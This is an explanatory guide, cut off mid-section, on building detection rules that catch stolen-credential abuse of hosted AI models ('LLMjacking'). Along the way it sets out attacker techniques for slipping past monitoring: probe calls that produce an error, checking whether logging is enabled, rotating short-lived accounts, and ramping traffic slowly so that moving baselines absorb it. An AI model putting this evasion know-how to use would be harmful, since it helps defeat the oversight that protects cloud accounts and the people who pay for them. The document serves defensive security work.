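# Detecting Anomalous Third-Party Access to AI Systems: Rules for Call Volume, Out-of-Scope Requests and Credential Misuse

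## Third-party access, its logs and the parts of a detection rule

Anomaly detection for third-party access means searching an AI system's logs for signs that an outsider is using the system in a way nobody agreed to. A *third party* is an outside person, firm or program with access to an organisation's AI system. Most of the signs are simple, such as far more calls than usual, a request for a model the outsider isn't approved to use, repeated failed logins, or a key used from an unfamiliar network address. The logs are too long to read line by line, so organisations write *detection rules*, which are stored queries that run over the logs and raise an alert when a condition is met. The rules usually run in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many places. A person then reviews the alert and decides whether it points to a real problem.

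### Who the third parties are

The most obvious group is customers, who send requests to a model over the network and get its answers back. *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes the example of clinics that send cases to a diagnosis model, while the firm behind the model watches for unusual volumes or kinds of query. A clinic that used a paediatric model on elderly patients would stand out, but so would a clinic with faulty software, so an anomaly is not necessarily misuse.

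Contractors and vendors work inside the organisation's own environment, for instance to fine-tune a model or maintain the data it uses. Integrations are programs that act for a customer or a vendor. They make calls without a person present, so thousands of calls at three in the morning can be normal for an integration but very unusual for a contractor.

The logs record *principals* rather than these categories. A principal is the identity under which the system logs a request (a user, role, service account or key). One vendor may have five principals, and another may have twenty employees sharing one. Someone therefore has to keep a list that links each principal to a firm and to an owner, the named person or team responsible for that principal.

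### What they hold

A *credential* is the secret that proves a principal's identity. A contractor who logs in by hand uses a password and often a second check. Programs can't easily log in this way, so many services let a logged-in user generate keys that programs use on the user's behalf, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

Keys differ most in how long they last. A *long-term key* works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived key expires automatically, often within hours. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, long-term access keys start with the letters AKIA and belong to individual users. AWS issues short-lived keys mostly to *roles*, which are identities that a person or program takes on for a session.

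Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that provides access to models from several AI companies, also accepts *bearer keys*. With an ordinary AWS access key, the client signs each request with a secret but never sends the secret itself. A bearer key is sent with the request, and anyone who has a copy can use it. AWS's *API keys* lists two types. The short-term type lasts up to 12 hours, or until the session behind it ends. It carries the permissions of whoever made it and works only in the region where it was generated. The long-term type lasts until an expiry date that its maker sets, whereas an AKIA key has no expiry date. AWS recommends the long-term type only for exploration.

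A long-term bearer key can give a vendor broad permissions, which AWS attaches to a user it creates behind each key. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* rightly presents the key's restriction to Bedrock as a security advantage. But Elastic, whose SIEM comes with a public library of rules, points out in *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* that the permissions attached to a key made in the AWS console go well beyond calling models. They include deleting custom models and guardrails, the content filters around a model. They also include viewing some of the account's identity, network and encryption settings, which becomes possible once somebody adds ordinary AWS credentials to the hidden user.

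So it matters what kind of request a principal makes. An *inference call* makes a model produce output. An *administrative request* changes or inspects the surroundings: it lists models, switches on access to one, alters the logging or deletes a guardrail. A customer normally has no reason to send administrative requests at all, and a single one from a customer's key may deserve an alert. A single inference call almost never does. Contractors may legitimately send both, and the organisation has to write down which ones belong to their approved scope, meaning the actions, models, endpoints, places and times it has granted them for a stated purpose. (An *endpoint* is an address at which a service accepts one kind of request.)

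### One log record, field by field

CloudTrail is AWS's log of requests. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* prints an example record for an inference call to Bedrock, with dummy names and addresses. These are the fields that matter most for detection:

| Field | Value in the record | Use in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 May 2026, 14:32:11 UTC | Puts the call inside or outside a period |
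| Principal | User `userxyz` in account 111122223333 | Separates one third party's calls from another's |
| Key | An AKIA access key, plus a flag that the caller used a bearer key | Shows which credential to revoke, or at least its type |
| Action | `CreateInference` | Separates inference from administration |
| Model | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-7` | Allows a comparison with the models granted |
| Source address | 192.0.2.0 | Allows a comparison with the third party's known addresses |
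| Client software | `OpenAI/Python 1.50.0` | Reveals a change of tool |
| Outcome | No error code | Separates calls that worked from calls that failed |

The principal looks like the most reliable field, since AWS marks the identity field as mandatory in every CloudTrail record. Even so, when a program fails to authenticate at AWS's gateway for AI agents, AWS's sample record has an empty principal and the account name "anonymous". A rule that counts failures per principal would group all such callers together, so the rule has to count by source address instead.

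For bearer keys, the record has a flag and a type, but AWS does not log the key itself. *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, from the security company Wiz, describes a partial workaround that uses the principal. If the principal is a user, the caller had a long-term bearer key, and if it is a role, a short-term one. By that test, `userxyz` had a long-term key.

The caller's program reports its own client software, so a thief can fake this value, though many don't. Unit 42 lists a plain Go client string among the signs of recent key thefts, but plenty of legitimate programs send nearly the same string. The example record also has a free-text label, `"team": "platform"`, which AWS copies from the request. Anyone who holds the key can write any team name there, so the label doesn't prove who is calling.

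A single log record is seldom enough to establish misuse. In an incident that AWS reconstructed on its security blog, the first suspicious record was a failed attempt at 15:53:49 to create a user called `adm1n`. A call to Amazon's Nova Pro model followed about an hour and a half later, at 17:25:48. An analyst could connect the two because both came from the role `webdev` at the same source address.

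### What the log leaves out

CloudTrail's largest omission is the prompt. It records that somebody called a model, and which model, but not the text of the prompt or the response. To capture that text, an AWS customer needs a second log, invocation logging, which is off by default and is described in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Its records hold the full request and response (bodies above 100 KB go into separate files), the model, the principal, and the number of input and output tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers meter and bill. The documented format doesn't include the source address or client software, so an analyst who wants to know both what a caller asked and where the request came from has to join the two logs, presumably on the request identifier that each contains.

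A log may not even show that a call happened. AWS divides CloudTrail records into *management events*, which CloudTrail keeps by default, and *data events*, which it keeps only if the customer asks and pays. Despite the names, calls that use a model can fall into either category. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, ordinary inference calls on Bedrock's older endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, are management events, while calls to AI agents are data events. Inference calls on the newer endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, are also data events.

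CloudTrail does not record inference calls through the newer endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, unless someone turns that on, and invocation logging does not cover the endpoint at all. An organisation that never changed these settings may therefore have no record of a third party's inference calls through it, although CloudTrail would still show the administrative requests. AWS also warns that existing queries that filter on the older endpoint's source names will miss the newer one, so those queries need updating as well.

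### The first report of LLMjacking

Attackers understood these gaps by 6 May 2024, when the cloud-security company Sysdig published the first report of what it called LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. The report, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a server running an unpatched version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. Their script could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI and Azure. Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that sits between buyers and a pool of stolen keys and lets the thieves sell access without handing the keys over.

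The attackers tested the key by asking a Claude model for an answer with a maximum length of minus one token, which made Bedrock return an error. "Access denied" would have meant that the key could not be used to call the model, whereas an error about the invalid length meant that the key worked and the model was available. The test generated no billable text. The attackers also sent an administrative request to read the invocation-logging settings. The proxy software has a stated policy of not using AWS keys with logging enabled, which it justifies as protecting its users' "privacy".

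Brucato used Bedrock's quota and prices for Claude 2 to estimate the possible damage. The quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in a region, and the average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per thousand tokens. An attacker who used the full quota would therefore cost the victim $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in one region and $46,080 a day in four. This is a worst-case estimate that assumes every quota is full around the clock, not a reported loss. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than twice that, at over $100,000 a day.

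The 2024 report came with a detection rule for Falco, an open-source monitoring tool. The rule raises a warning whenever a Bedrock model call ends in the invalid-request error. It needs only one record and three fields, and it must have worked well for a while. But Sysdig's last record of a model call with that error code dates from 8 July 2024, two months after the rule came out. Sysdig's *Bedrock Slip* reports that CloudTrail then began to show these failed calls without the error, as though they had succeeded. The attackers' trick still worked, but the rule no longer detected it. A rule can stop working in this way without anyone editing it, and an absence of warnings could mean either that the rule is broken or that there is nothing to detect.

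### The parts of a rule

Most detection rules have the same seven parts, whichever product runs them. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* shows all seven. Elastic wrote it to catch people who send a model hundreds of similar queries to work out what was in its training data, but it will also catch other heavy use.

The *data source* is CloudTrail. Before counting, the *filter* keeps only successful calls to Bedrock under four action names. The *grouping key* is the field or fields by which a rule counts separately, here the combination of principal, account and model. The rule therefore doesn't add together calls from two vendors, or one vendor's calls to two models. The *window* is the span of time over which the rule counts, here the last 60 minutes. The *condition* is 500 calls or more, and the *schedule* is every 10 minutes. The rule's author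 sets the *severity* in advance so that analysts know what to open first. Here it is "medium", with a risk score of 47.

Small mistakes do the most harm in the filter. When a caller asks for a streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece, Bedrock writes a second record after the stream ends to log the token counts. AWS warns that this record has the same action name, principal, address and client software as the first, so a rule that counts every record would count each streamed call twice. Elastic's filter avoids this by requiring a field of request parameters, which the second record lacks. But if the customer's CloudTrail also captures Bedrock data events, AWS says that a further copy of each record arrives. The copy of the original call would pass the filter, so 250 streamed calls would count as 500. The filter also matches only the older event source, so the rule as published never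 counts calls through `bedrock-mantle`.

Because the rule runs every 10 minutes and checks the last 60, six successive runs count each call. A short burst of 500 calls can therefore raise the same alert six times unless the SIEM suppresses the repeats. If records arrive promptly, a burst of up to 50 minutes always fits entirely within at least one run's window. A 55-minute burst may not, because one run can happen before the burst ends and the next run's window can start after the burst began.

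### Four forms

The condition can take many shapes, but four basic forms cover most of the published rules.

**Single-event match.** This type of rule alerts on a single matching record, so it needs no time window or grouping key. For example, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* alerts whenever anyone switches on access to a Bedrock model. It matches successful requests for any of three administrative actions. This form suits rare, consequential requests, but it catches only the actions it specifies. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* reproduces an Elastic rule that matches changes to the logging settings. The attackers of 2024 only read those settings, which is a separate action that the rule doesn't match.

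A **count threshold** rule alerts when events reach a fixed number, for example when one principal calls one model 500 times within an hour. No single call is suspicious on its own. Elastic concedes that a fixed number catches only the obvious cases and misses anyone who spaces out the calls or spreads them over several credentials.

**First occurrence.** Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026) alerts the first time a given identity changes a Bedrock knowledge base, the store of documents from which a model draws its answers. The rule compares each new value with a *baseline*, the record of normal behaviour, which here is the set of values that appeared during a history window. Elastic's *New terms rules* gives examples with windows of 14 and 30 days and allows combinations of up to three fields, so a known user and a known computer can still form a new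 pair. If the window is too short, too many values look new and cause false alarms. I expect this problem to be worse with third parties than with employees, because a customer who calls once a quarter looks new every time under a 30-day window.

A rule can require an **ordered sequence** of events. For example, it can alert when a long-term key lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Each step is harmless alone. Elastic argues in *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* that the combination is unusual, because production systems almost always use roles with short-lived credentials and don't need to find out which models exist. Elastic rates the alert "high", with a risk score of 73. The most likely false alarm is a developer trying Bedrock for the first time with a personal key.

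This rule runs every 10 minutes and searches the last 30. The look-back has to be longer than the 15 minutes allowed between the two steps, because if the second step happens just after a run, the first may be 25 minutes old by the next run. Thirty minutes covers that and leaves five for records that arrive late. The rule misses an intruder who tries to call models without listing them first. Brucato's account of the 2024 attack mentions only direct attempts to call models, with no listing.

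### Detecting and preventing

A detection rule flags anomalous access, but other controls are needed to prevent it. Permissions determine which requests a principal can make, rate limits (AWS calls them quotas) determine how many it can make per minute, and spending caps determine how much it can spend. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a catalogue entry on the abuse of Bedrock, lists detection measures (logs, alarms and anomaly detection) separately from preventive ones (policies that deny access to particular models or limit each principal to what its work requires).

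For some third parties, tight permissions are almost enough on their own, but they don't stop a thief from making permitted calls with a stolen key. Nuth (2026) observes in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* that a configuration check can't distinguish a data scientist testing prompts from a thief using the same key, because both have a valid credential and both make a permitted call. Their calls differ in volume, timing, location and choice of model, which can be detected only by monitoring behaviour. Nuth heads cloud product marketing at Tenable, which sells detection software, but the argument doesn't depend on Tenable's product.

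Unit 42 found that many AI providers don't cap how many tokens an account can use, because customers with unpredictable workloads don't want interruptions. Where a cap does exist, thieves with a privileged developer's account can remove it, and some also turn off the usage alerts. AWS notes that intruders sometimes request a higher Bedrock quota. That request leaves a record that a single-event rule can match. A strict cap can also hurt legitimate users, who are locked out when a thief uses up the quota.

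Detection alone works no better, mostly because it is slow. Nuth describes a November 2025 intrusion in which the attacker went from leaked AWS credentials to full administrator control in under 10 minutes, calling several Bedrock models on the way. Both scheduled Elastic rules above run every 10 minutes, so even with instant log delivery, the first alert could easily have come after the attacker controlled the account. If the stolen credential had lacked a permission the attacker needed, AWS would have refused the requests that required it immediately. It would also have logged those failed requests, like the one to create `adm1n`, for a rule to find.

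## Abnormal call volume

People steal access to AI models to use it or sell it, so the number of calls made with a stolen key usually rises. A volume rule counts a principal's calls in a time window and raises an alert when the count is abnormally high. "Abnormally high" can mean three things.

### Three meanings of "abnormal"

A *fixed limit* is a preset number of calls allowed for every principal, such as 500 an hour. A *historical baseline* compares a principal's call volume with its past volume. A *peer baseline* compares it with the volume of similar principals over the same period.

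Fixed limits, historical rules and peer rules can produce different results for the same hour. Suppose a clinic's key normally makes 40 calls an hour to a diagnosis model and then makes 200. A fixed limit of 500 would not trigger an alert, but a historical rule probably would, because 200 is five times the key's own average. If a flu outbreak had also pushed every other clinic to about 200 calls, a peer rule would not trigger an alert.

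A fixed limit works from the first day and is easy to understand. A historical baseline requires weeks of logs for each principal. A peer baseline requires a group of principals that do similar work, which an organisation may have among its customers but rarely among its contractors.

### Elastic's 500-call rule

Elastic's June 2026 rule for Amazon Bedrock uses a fixed limit and fires when one principal makes 500 successful calls to one model within an hour. The alert lists the source addresses, client programs, access keys and regions behind the calls, so an analyst can quickly check whether the extra traffic comes from somewhere new.

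No single threshold suits every principal. If a key normally makes 40 calls an hour, a thief could add another 459 without an alert, or about 11,000 a day. Because the rule counts each model separately, a thief who used five models could make several times as many. But a chat application with 30 users who each send 20 messages an hour makes 600 calls an hour, so it triggers the rule whenever it is busy.

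Elastic acknowledges that automated agents, chat applications, services that look up documents before answering, evaluation runs and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold", and it tells customers to adjust the threshold to their own traffic. These uses account for a large share of what companies do with Bedrock.

The rule also misses slow or spread-out probing. In Elastic's view, reliable detection would need a statistical model of each principal's normal call rate and of the answers it gets. Under Elastic's triage guide, an analyst instead checks by hand whether the count is above the principal's own history for that AI model, and only for principals that have already reached 500.

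Some vendors don't publish a threshold. Datadog's *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests* describes a test-stage rule for detecting a "spike" in chat requests to a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It doesn't define a spike, so customers can't tell from the description what the rule would miss.

### The arithmetic of a baseline

The most common historical rule sets the limit at the mean of a principal's past hourly call counts plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts scatter around the mean. The multiple is often three, which gives a "three-sigma" limit.

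If calls from the key that averages 40 an hour arrive independently and at a steady rate, the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, so the three-sigma limit is 40 + 3 × 6.3, or about 59. The hourly count would exceed 59 about once in 530 hours, or once every three weeks, which most teams could tolerate.

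Real calls are rarely independent. One question to an agent can produce dozens of calls, and a nightly job may send its whole batch at once. Suppose the true standard deviation is 20. A limit of 59 is then less than one standard deviation above the mean, and under a normal approximation about 17% of ordinary hours exceed it. That is about four false alarms a day from one key.

Using the measured standard deviation instead moves the limit to 100. If call counts followed a bell curve, this limit would produce about one false alarm a month. But counts can't go below zero and occasionally go very high, so their distribution usually has a long upper tail. If the counts follow a gamma distribution (a skewed curve of roughly this shape) with the same mean and standard deviation, about 1% of hours exceed 100, which is a false alarm every four days. The two distributions give nearly the same false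 alarm rate for a limit of 59, but for the more practical limit of 100, the gamma distribution's rate is more than seven times the bell curve's.

A *quantile* rule doesn't assume that call counts follow a particular distribution. It sorts the past hourly counts and sets the limit at, for example, the value that only one hour in a thousand exceeded. This needs a lot of history, since a thousand hours is about six weeks. If future traffic resembles past traffic, the organisation can choose its false-alarm rate by choosing the quantile. At one hour in a thousand, an organisation with 200 keys would get about five alerts a day.

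A customer's normal traffic can also change over time, for example from 40 calls an hour in spring to 90 by autumn. A *moving average* follows the change by using only recent data, such as the last seven days. A common variant updates the average each day to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new day's count, so older days gradually matter less.

Much of the variation in hourly call volume comes from differences between times of day and days of the week. A key might make 69 calls an hour during a 50-hour working week and 28 an hour the rest of the time. Its overall mean would be about 40 and its standard deviation about 20, even if the calls within each period arrived at random. An *hour-of-week* baseline keeps a separate average for each of the week's 168 hours. For this key, the three-sigma limits would be about 94 in working hours and 44 at other times. If a thief brought the hourly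 total to 70 calls at 3 a.m., it would exceed the hour-of-week limit but not a single limit of 100 based on the overall mean and standard deviation.

The drawback is a lack of data. CloudTrail's event history covers only the last 90 days of AWS management events, which gives 12 or 13 values for any one hour of the week, and a public holiday or two can distort them. A coarser split into working hours, nights and weekends is probably good enough for most third parties. AWS customers can also leave the statistics to GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, which looks for anomalous behaviour that may indicate abuse of language models.

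### Half a million calls in eight hours

The worst thefts happen so fast that this precision does not matter. The main recent evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had worked on several such intrusions during the year, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies on three continents. Some victims' charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to a passage from the report quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

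*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 calls a second. If all the calls came from one principal and went to one model, they would have passed a limit of 500 in about half a minute. A rule that runs every 10 minutes could miss over 10,000 calls between runs at that rate, but it would still have left more than seven hours to revoke the key.

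Resale helps to explain such volumes. Google calls the gateways that resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, and it ran up almost $1 million in costs for a single victim. Covering that bill would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the business makes sense only because someone else pays for the tokens. The gateways also hide where requests come from, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, so a victim may not see the subscribers' addresses in its logs.

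Thieves often check quietly that a stolen key works before using it heavily. One group in Google's report tested each stolen key by requesting a single token of output. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* that the victim's detection tools missed the tests. No volume rule could be expected to catch them, since they add almost nothing to the call count. Antipov (2026) notes in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours") that Google advises organisations to watch for such requests specifically. Some ordinary programs also ask for one-token answers, such as yes or no, so a rule that flags these requests would need to exempt those programs.

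### A trickle before the flood

In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) studied a case from October 2026 involving two corporate keys, whose compromise they trace to a breach at a vendor. The vendor's own systems had used both keys heavily. Each key went through both stages, first one successful test call and then between 14 and 120 unauthorised calls a day. The daily calls apparently came from a single program that kept checking that the keys still worked.

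Even 120 extra calls a day is only five an hour, too few to stand out on a key whose hourly count has a standard deviation of 20. A longer window helps because random variation partly cancels out while the extra calls add up. If the hours vary independently, five extra calls an hour come to 840 in a week, a little over three standard deviations of the weekly total.

A weekly rule would have been too late here, though. On one of the keys, preparations for heavy use began four days after the first test. By then, the extra calls could have reached about 480, or two and a half standard deviations. The attackers then made about 800,000 Bedrock calls in thirty hours, until someone dealt with the compromised key. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and 36% of the successful ones went to Claude Opus 5. At the average rate, successful calls to that model would have reached 500 in three and a half minutes.

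So Elastic's rule, or almost any other volume rule, would have detected the surge in calls but missed the few calls made over the four days before it. Detecting those earlier calls requires other evidence, such as the unfamiliar client program that sent them.

### Calls, tokens and cost

A one-word question and a 300-page document each count as one call. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Stony Brook University researchers planted working keys as bait. Someone emptied the account behind one OpenAI key in under 24 hours with 143 requests, which carried over 18 million input tokens, or about 126,000 each.

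A limit of 500 calls an hour would not have been triggered even if all of the thief's 143 calls had arrived in the same hour. Spread over the day, they average about six an hour, which would not stand out against the historical baseline of a moderately busy key either. A token limit would detect them much more easily. If the key normally made 40 calls an hour with 2,000 input tokens each, one of the thief's requests would have contained more than the 80,000 tokens of a normal hour's traffic.

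Vendors already offer rules of this kind. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* finds the largest number of input tokens in any one request and counts the requests. A rule from the security company Panther, listed in Rulehound's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Abnormal Token Usage*, looks for total token use far above a preset threshold. The size of the largest request is a good sign of a sudden change in behaviour, but total use tracks the victim's bill more closely. Both rules read Bedrock's invocation logs, which an organisation has to switch on first.

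Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and far more for their strongest models than for their small ones. The cost of a call is its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. If one model charged $1 per million input tokens and another charged $15, the same 18 million input tokens would cost $18 on the first and $270 on the second. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential loss from a hijacked account at over $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, nearly three times its earlier figure. Thieves don't pay for the calls, so they have good reason to choose expensive models. In the October case, the Opus models received three quarters of the successful calls.

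An organisation can calculate the cost of its calls from its own logs and a price list, without waiting for the provider's bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who discovered the misuse of his account when he opened a bill for $25,000.

The call count is still needed. Someone who probes a model with 500 questions of 200 tokens each uses 100,000 tokens, fewer than the Stony Brook thief used in one request. Probing produces many small calls, while draining an account may take only a few large ones, so a sensible set of rules limits both calls and tokens.

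| Case | Calls per hour | Limit of 500 calls an hour | Token or cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a million calls in eight hours | At least 62,500 | Passed in about half a minute | Would fire |
| Flood on the vendor's key | About 27,000 | Passed within minutes | Would fire |
| Daily checks on the same key | 5 or fewer | Never reached | Unlikely to fire |
| Drained OpenAI key | About 6 | Never reached | Would fire |

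### Quota requests as a warning

A request for a higher quota can reveal an intruder. AWS gives the example of a request to raise the number of Bedrock model calls an account can make per minute. CloudTrail logs this request as `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease`, from the event source `servicequotas.amazonaws.com`, and a rule that matches this record may raise an alert before the expensive calls begin.

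A single quota request justifies an alert if it comes from a third party that only calls models. The organisation's own engineers routinely make these requests before a launch, so in their case the analyst should ask whether a launch was planned. AWS points out that CloudTrail marks inference calls as read-only, so an analyst who filters the event history for changes would see the quota request but none of the model calls that followed it.

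Looking up a quota is a weaker sign, because monitoring tools do it too. In the October case, a script looked up the quotas for Bedrock and for Amazon's rented servers, and the flood started from the same address 22 seconds later. No scheduled rule could have prevented the flood, but an alert within 10 minutes would still have come more than a day before the attackers lost the key. Within half an hour, a second machine made over a thousand calls in less than a minute to map quotas and available models across regions. Most of these were presumably administrative requests, which a count of inference calls leaves out, so it's worth setting a separate, much lower limit for them.

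Many attackers never need a quota increase, so quota alerts miss them. The key in this case allowed calls that AWS could route to any region, which spread the load enough that AWS rejected only about 6% of them for exceeding a rate limit. Google's report describes another attacker who got around rate limits by creating and deleting short-lived service accounts, a method the report calls "burn and rotate".

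### New customers and planned launches

Burn and rotate also defeats historical baselines, because a service account that is a few minutes old has no history. The simplest fix is to also count calls across the whole cloud account or project, since that total includes the traffic from all these short-lived identities.

Honest new customers pose the same problem, because they have no normal behaviour yet and their first week may be a trial that looks nothing like later use. An organisation can set a fixed limit at two or three times the volume the customer expected when it applied for access. It can also use a peer baseline, though this needs more care than it seems to.

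Suppose nine clinics use the same model and make 22, 30, 35, 38, 40, 44, 51, 60 and 400 calls in an hour. A three-sigma rule misses the obvious outlier, because the 400 calls raise the mean to 80 and the standard deviation to about 120, which puts the limit at about 440. In any group of ten or fewer, no member can be three standard deviations above the mean if the calculation includes that member.

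The *median*, or middle value, barely changes when one clinic makes far more calls than the others. Here the median is 40, and the median of the nine distances from it is 10. Statisticians multiply that distance by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 14.8. The limit is then 40 + 3 × 14.8, or about 84, and the clinic with 400 calls is far above it. Peers must also be roughly the same size. A hospital chain among nine small clinics would trigger an alert every hour, so it makes sense to divide calls by the number of staff or patients before comparing.

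An organisation that has never used the AI service has a baseline of zero, so a single call is abnormal. The organisation doesn't need statistics to detect it, only someone to receive the alert. In several of the incidents in Google's report, the victim had not switched the service on, and the attackers did it themselves. Sugue reports that Google wants companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

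Legitimate launches are harder to handle because they do cause abnormal traffic. If a customer releases a new feature to all its users, its traffic may rise tenfold overnight, which should trigger every rule based on past volume. The source of the traffic often helps to distinguish a launch from a theft. Launch traffic usually comes from servers and software that the customer already uses, whereas the October flood first came from a home internet address, although heavy use of that key had previously come from the vendor's own infrastructure. An organisation can also ask third parties to announce launches and raise the limit for an announced period. The higher limit needs an expiry date, because otherwise it would still apply if someone stole the key later.

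### When abuse becomes the baseline

A baseline that keeps updating will eventually include the abuse. For example, a rule might raise an alert when a day's calls are more than twice the average of the previous seven days. If a thief suddenly increases traffic tenfold and keeps it there, the rule raises alerts for four days. By the fifth day, the average has risen so much that the same traffic is only 1.6 times the average, and the alerts stop even though the abuse continues.

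A thief can avoid the alerts by increasing traffic gradually. If daily calls grow by 20% a day from a steady start, each day's total is at most 1.94 times the average of the previous seven days, just under the limit. After 30 days, a key that made 960 calls a day would be making over 225,000, or 237 times as many. Real traffic is noisy, so a thief this close to the limit would probably trigger an alert by accident, but growth of 10% a day stays well below the limit and still increases traffic about 17-fold in a month.

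Each remedy has a drawback. The organisation can leave days with alerts out of the average until someone has reviewed them, which stops a sudden flood from becoming normal but does nothing about slow growth. It can compare today with a week that ended a month ago. Traffic growing 20% a day would then pass twice the old average on the fourth day, but a customer whose business is doing well could also pass that threshold. Or it can set a fixed ceiling on calls and on cost above the moving baseline. A ceiling lets some gradual theft through, but it doesn't rise with traffic unless a person raises it.

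## Requests outside the approved scope

Volume limits don't catch a single out-of-scope request. A contractor hired to test one model may try another, or somebody with the contractor's key may delete a content filter, and neither adds noticeably to the day's call count. A rule to detect such requests needs a record of what the organisation agreed to.

### A scope table

The approved scope is easiest to check against logs as a table with one row per grant. Here is one for Larkfield, an invented contractor that tests how a retailer's customer-service models answer questions about refunds:

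| Principal | Action | Model | Endpoint | Network | Time (UTC) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lark-eval`, a program | Inference | `support-3` | `/v1/chat` | 198.51.100.0/24 | Any hour until 30 June | Run the refund tests |
| `lark-lead`, a person | Inference | `support-3`, `support-4` | `/v1/chat` | 198.51.100.0/24 | Weekdays 08:00–18:00 until 30 June | Recheck failed tests |
| `lark-lead`, a person | Read results | None | `/v1/results` | 198.51.100.0/24 | Weekdays 08:00–18:00 until 30 June | Write the report |

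The network entry covers the 256 addresses that start with 198.51.100.

A request is in scope if it matches at least one row of the table in every column that a log can show. The rule has to compare the request with whole rows, because checking each column separately would allow a call from the program `lark-eval` to the model `support-4`. Both names appear in the table, but never in the same row, so that call is out of scope.

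A good log has a field for each of the first six columns but none for the purpose. If a Larkfield employee used `lark-eval` to draft a novel, all six fields would match, and only someone who read the prompts would notice. The purpose still belongs in the table because it explains why the other entries are there, which helps an analyst when a request falls just outside them.

### Refused, unapproved and new

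"Refused", "unapproved" and "new" each depend on a different record, though people often treat them as one thing. A request is *refused* if the system turns it down, which depends on the permissions engineers have set. It is *unapproved* if no row of the scope table matches it, which depends on what people agreed. It is *new* if the principal has not made that kind of request before, which depends on the earlier requests in the log.

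A request can be unapproved, refused or new in almost any combination. The system may refuse an approved request because an engineer mistyped a policy, or allow an unapproved one because the policy is too broad. An unapproved request that somebody repeats every day is new only the first time.

Suppose the retailer's log contains these five requests:

| Request | System's answer | In scope? | Made before? | Sensible response |
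|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lark-eval` calls `support-3` from 198.51.100.7 at 02:10 on a Tuesday | Success | Yes | Every night | None |
| `lark-eval` calls `support-4` from the same address | Refusal | No (model) | No | Alert if it continues |
| `lark-eval` deletes a guardrail | Success | No (action and endpoint) | No | Alert at once |
| `lark-lead` reads the test results from the office on a Monday morning | Success | Yes | No | Record it, no alert |
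| `lark-lead` calls `support-4` from 203.0.113.50 on a Saturday | Success | No (network and time) | Only from the office | Alert, then ask Larkfield |

The deletion is the most serious of the five, and a rule that flags only errors would miss it. It also shows that the retailer mistakenly gave a testing program permission to delete guardrails. The Saturday call may well be innocent, since people work from home before a deadline, but someone has to ask about it because a thief with a copy of the lead tester's credential would leave much the same record.

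### What a refusal, a missing address and a success tell a rule

A web service answers each request with a three-digit status code. Code 403 means that the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out, usually because an authenticated caller lacks permission. A missing or invalid credential normally produces a 401. A 403 therefore tends to be good evidence about a known caller, because the record shows who requested what. The caller can also infer from a 403 that something probably exists at that address.

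Code 404 means that the server found nothing at the address. Typing errors, programs that still call a retired model, and people who guess addresses all produce it. Counting *different* missing addresses separates the guessers from most of the rest. A program may retry one misspelt address 2,000 times in an hour, while someone who tries 25 plausible names for an unreleased model makes only 25 requests, each for a different address.

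Some services hide resources from people without permission by returning a 404, as GitHub does with private repositories. A provider that does this should log the real reason internally, because otherwise a concealed refusal looks the same as a typing error in its logs. The server may look up the requested address before it checks the credential, in which case the record has no principal and the rule has to group records by source address.

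A wrong guess at the host name, the part of the address before the first slash, usually leaves no trace because it fails in the internet's directory of names and never reaches the provider's server.

A success means only that the permission existed. To check whether anyone approved the request, the rule has to look it up in the scope table. Nearly all records in a healthy log are successes, so the rule has to look up almost every one, but each lookup takes little compute.

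CloudTrail records error names instead of status codes. For Bedrock, `AccessDeniedException` corresponds to a 403 and `ResourceNotFoundException` to a 404, while a successful call has no error code. Some failed calls are also logged without an error code, as Sysdig found with the invalid-length trick, so a missing code doesn't prove that a call succeeded.

### Four refusals for one model

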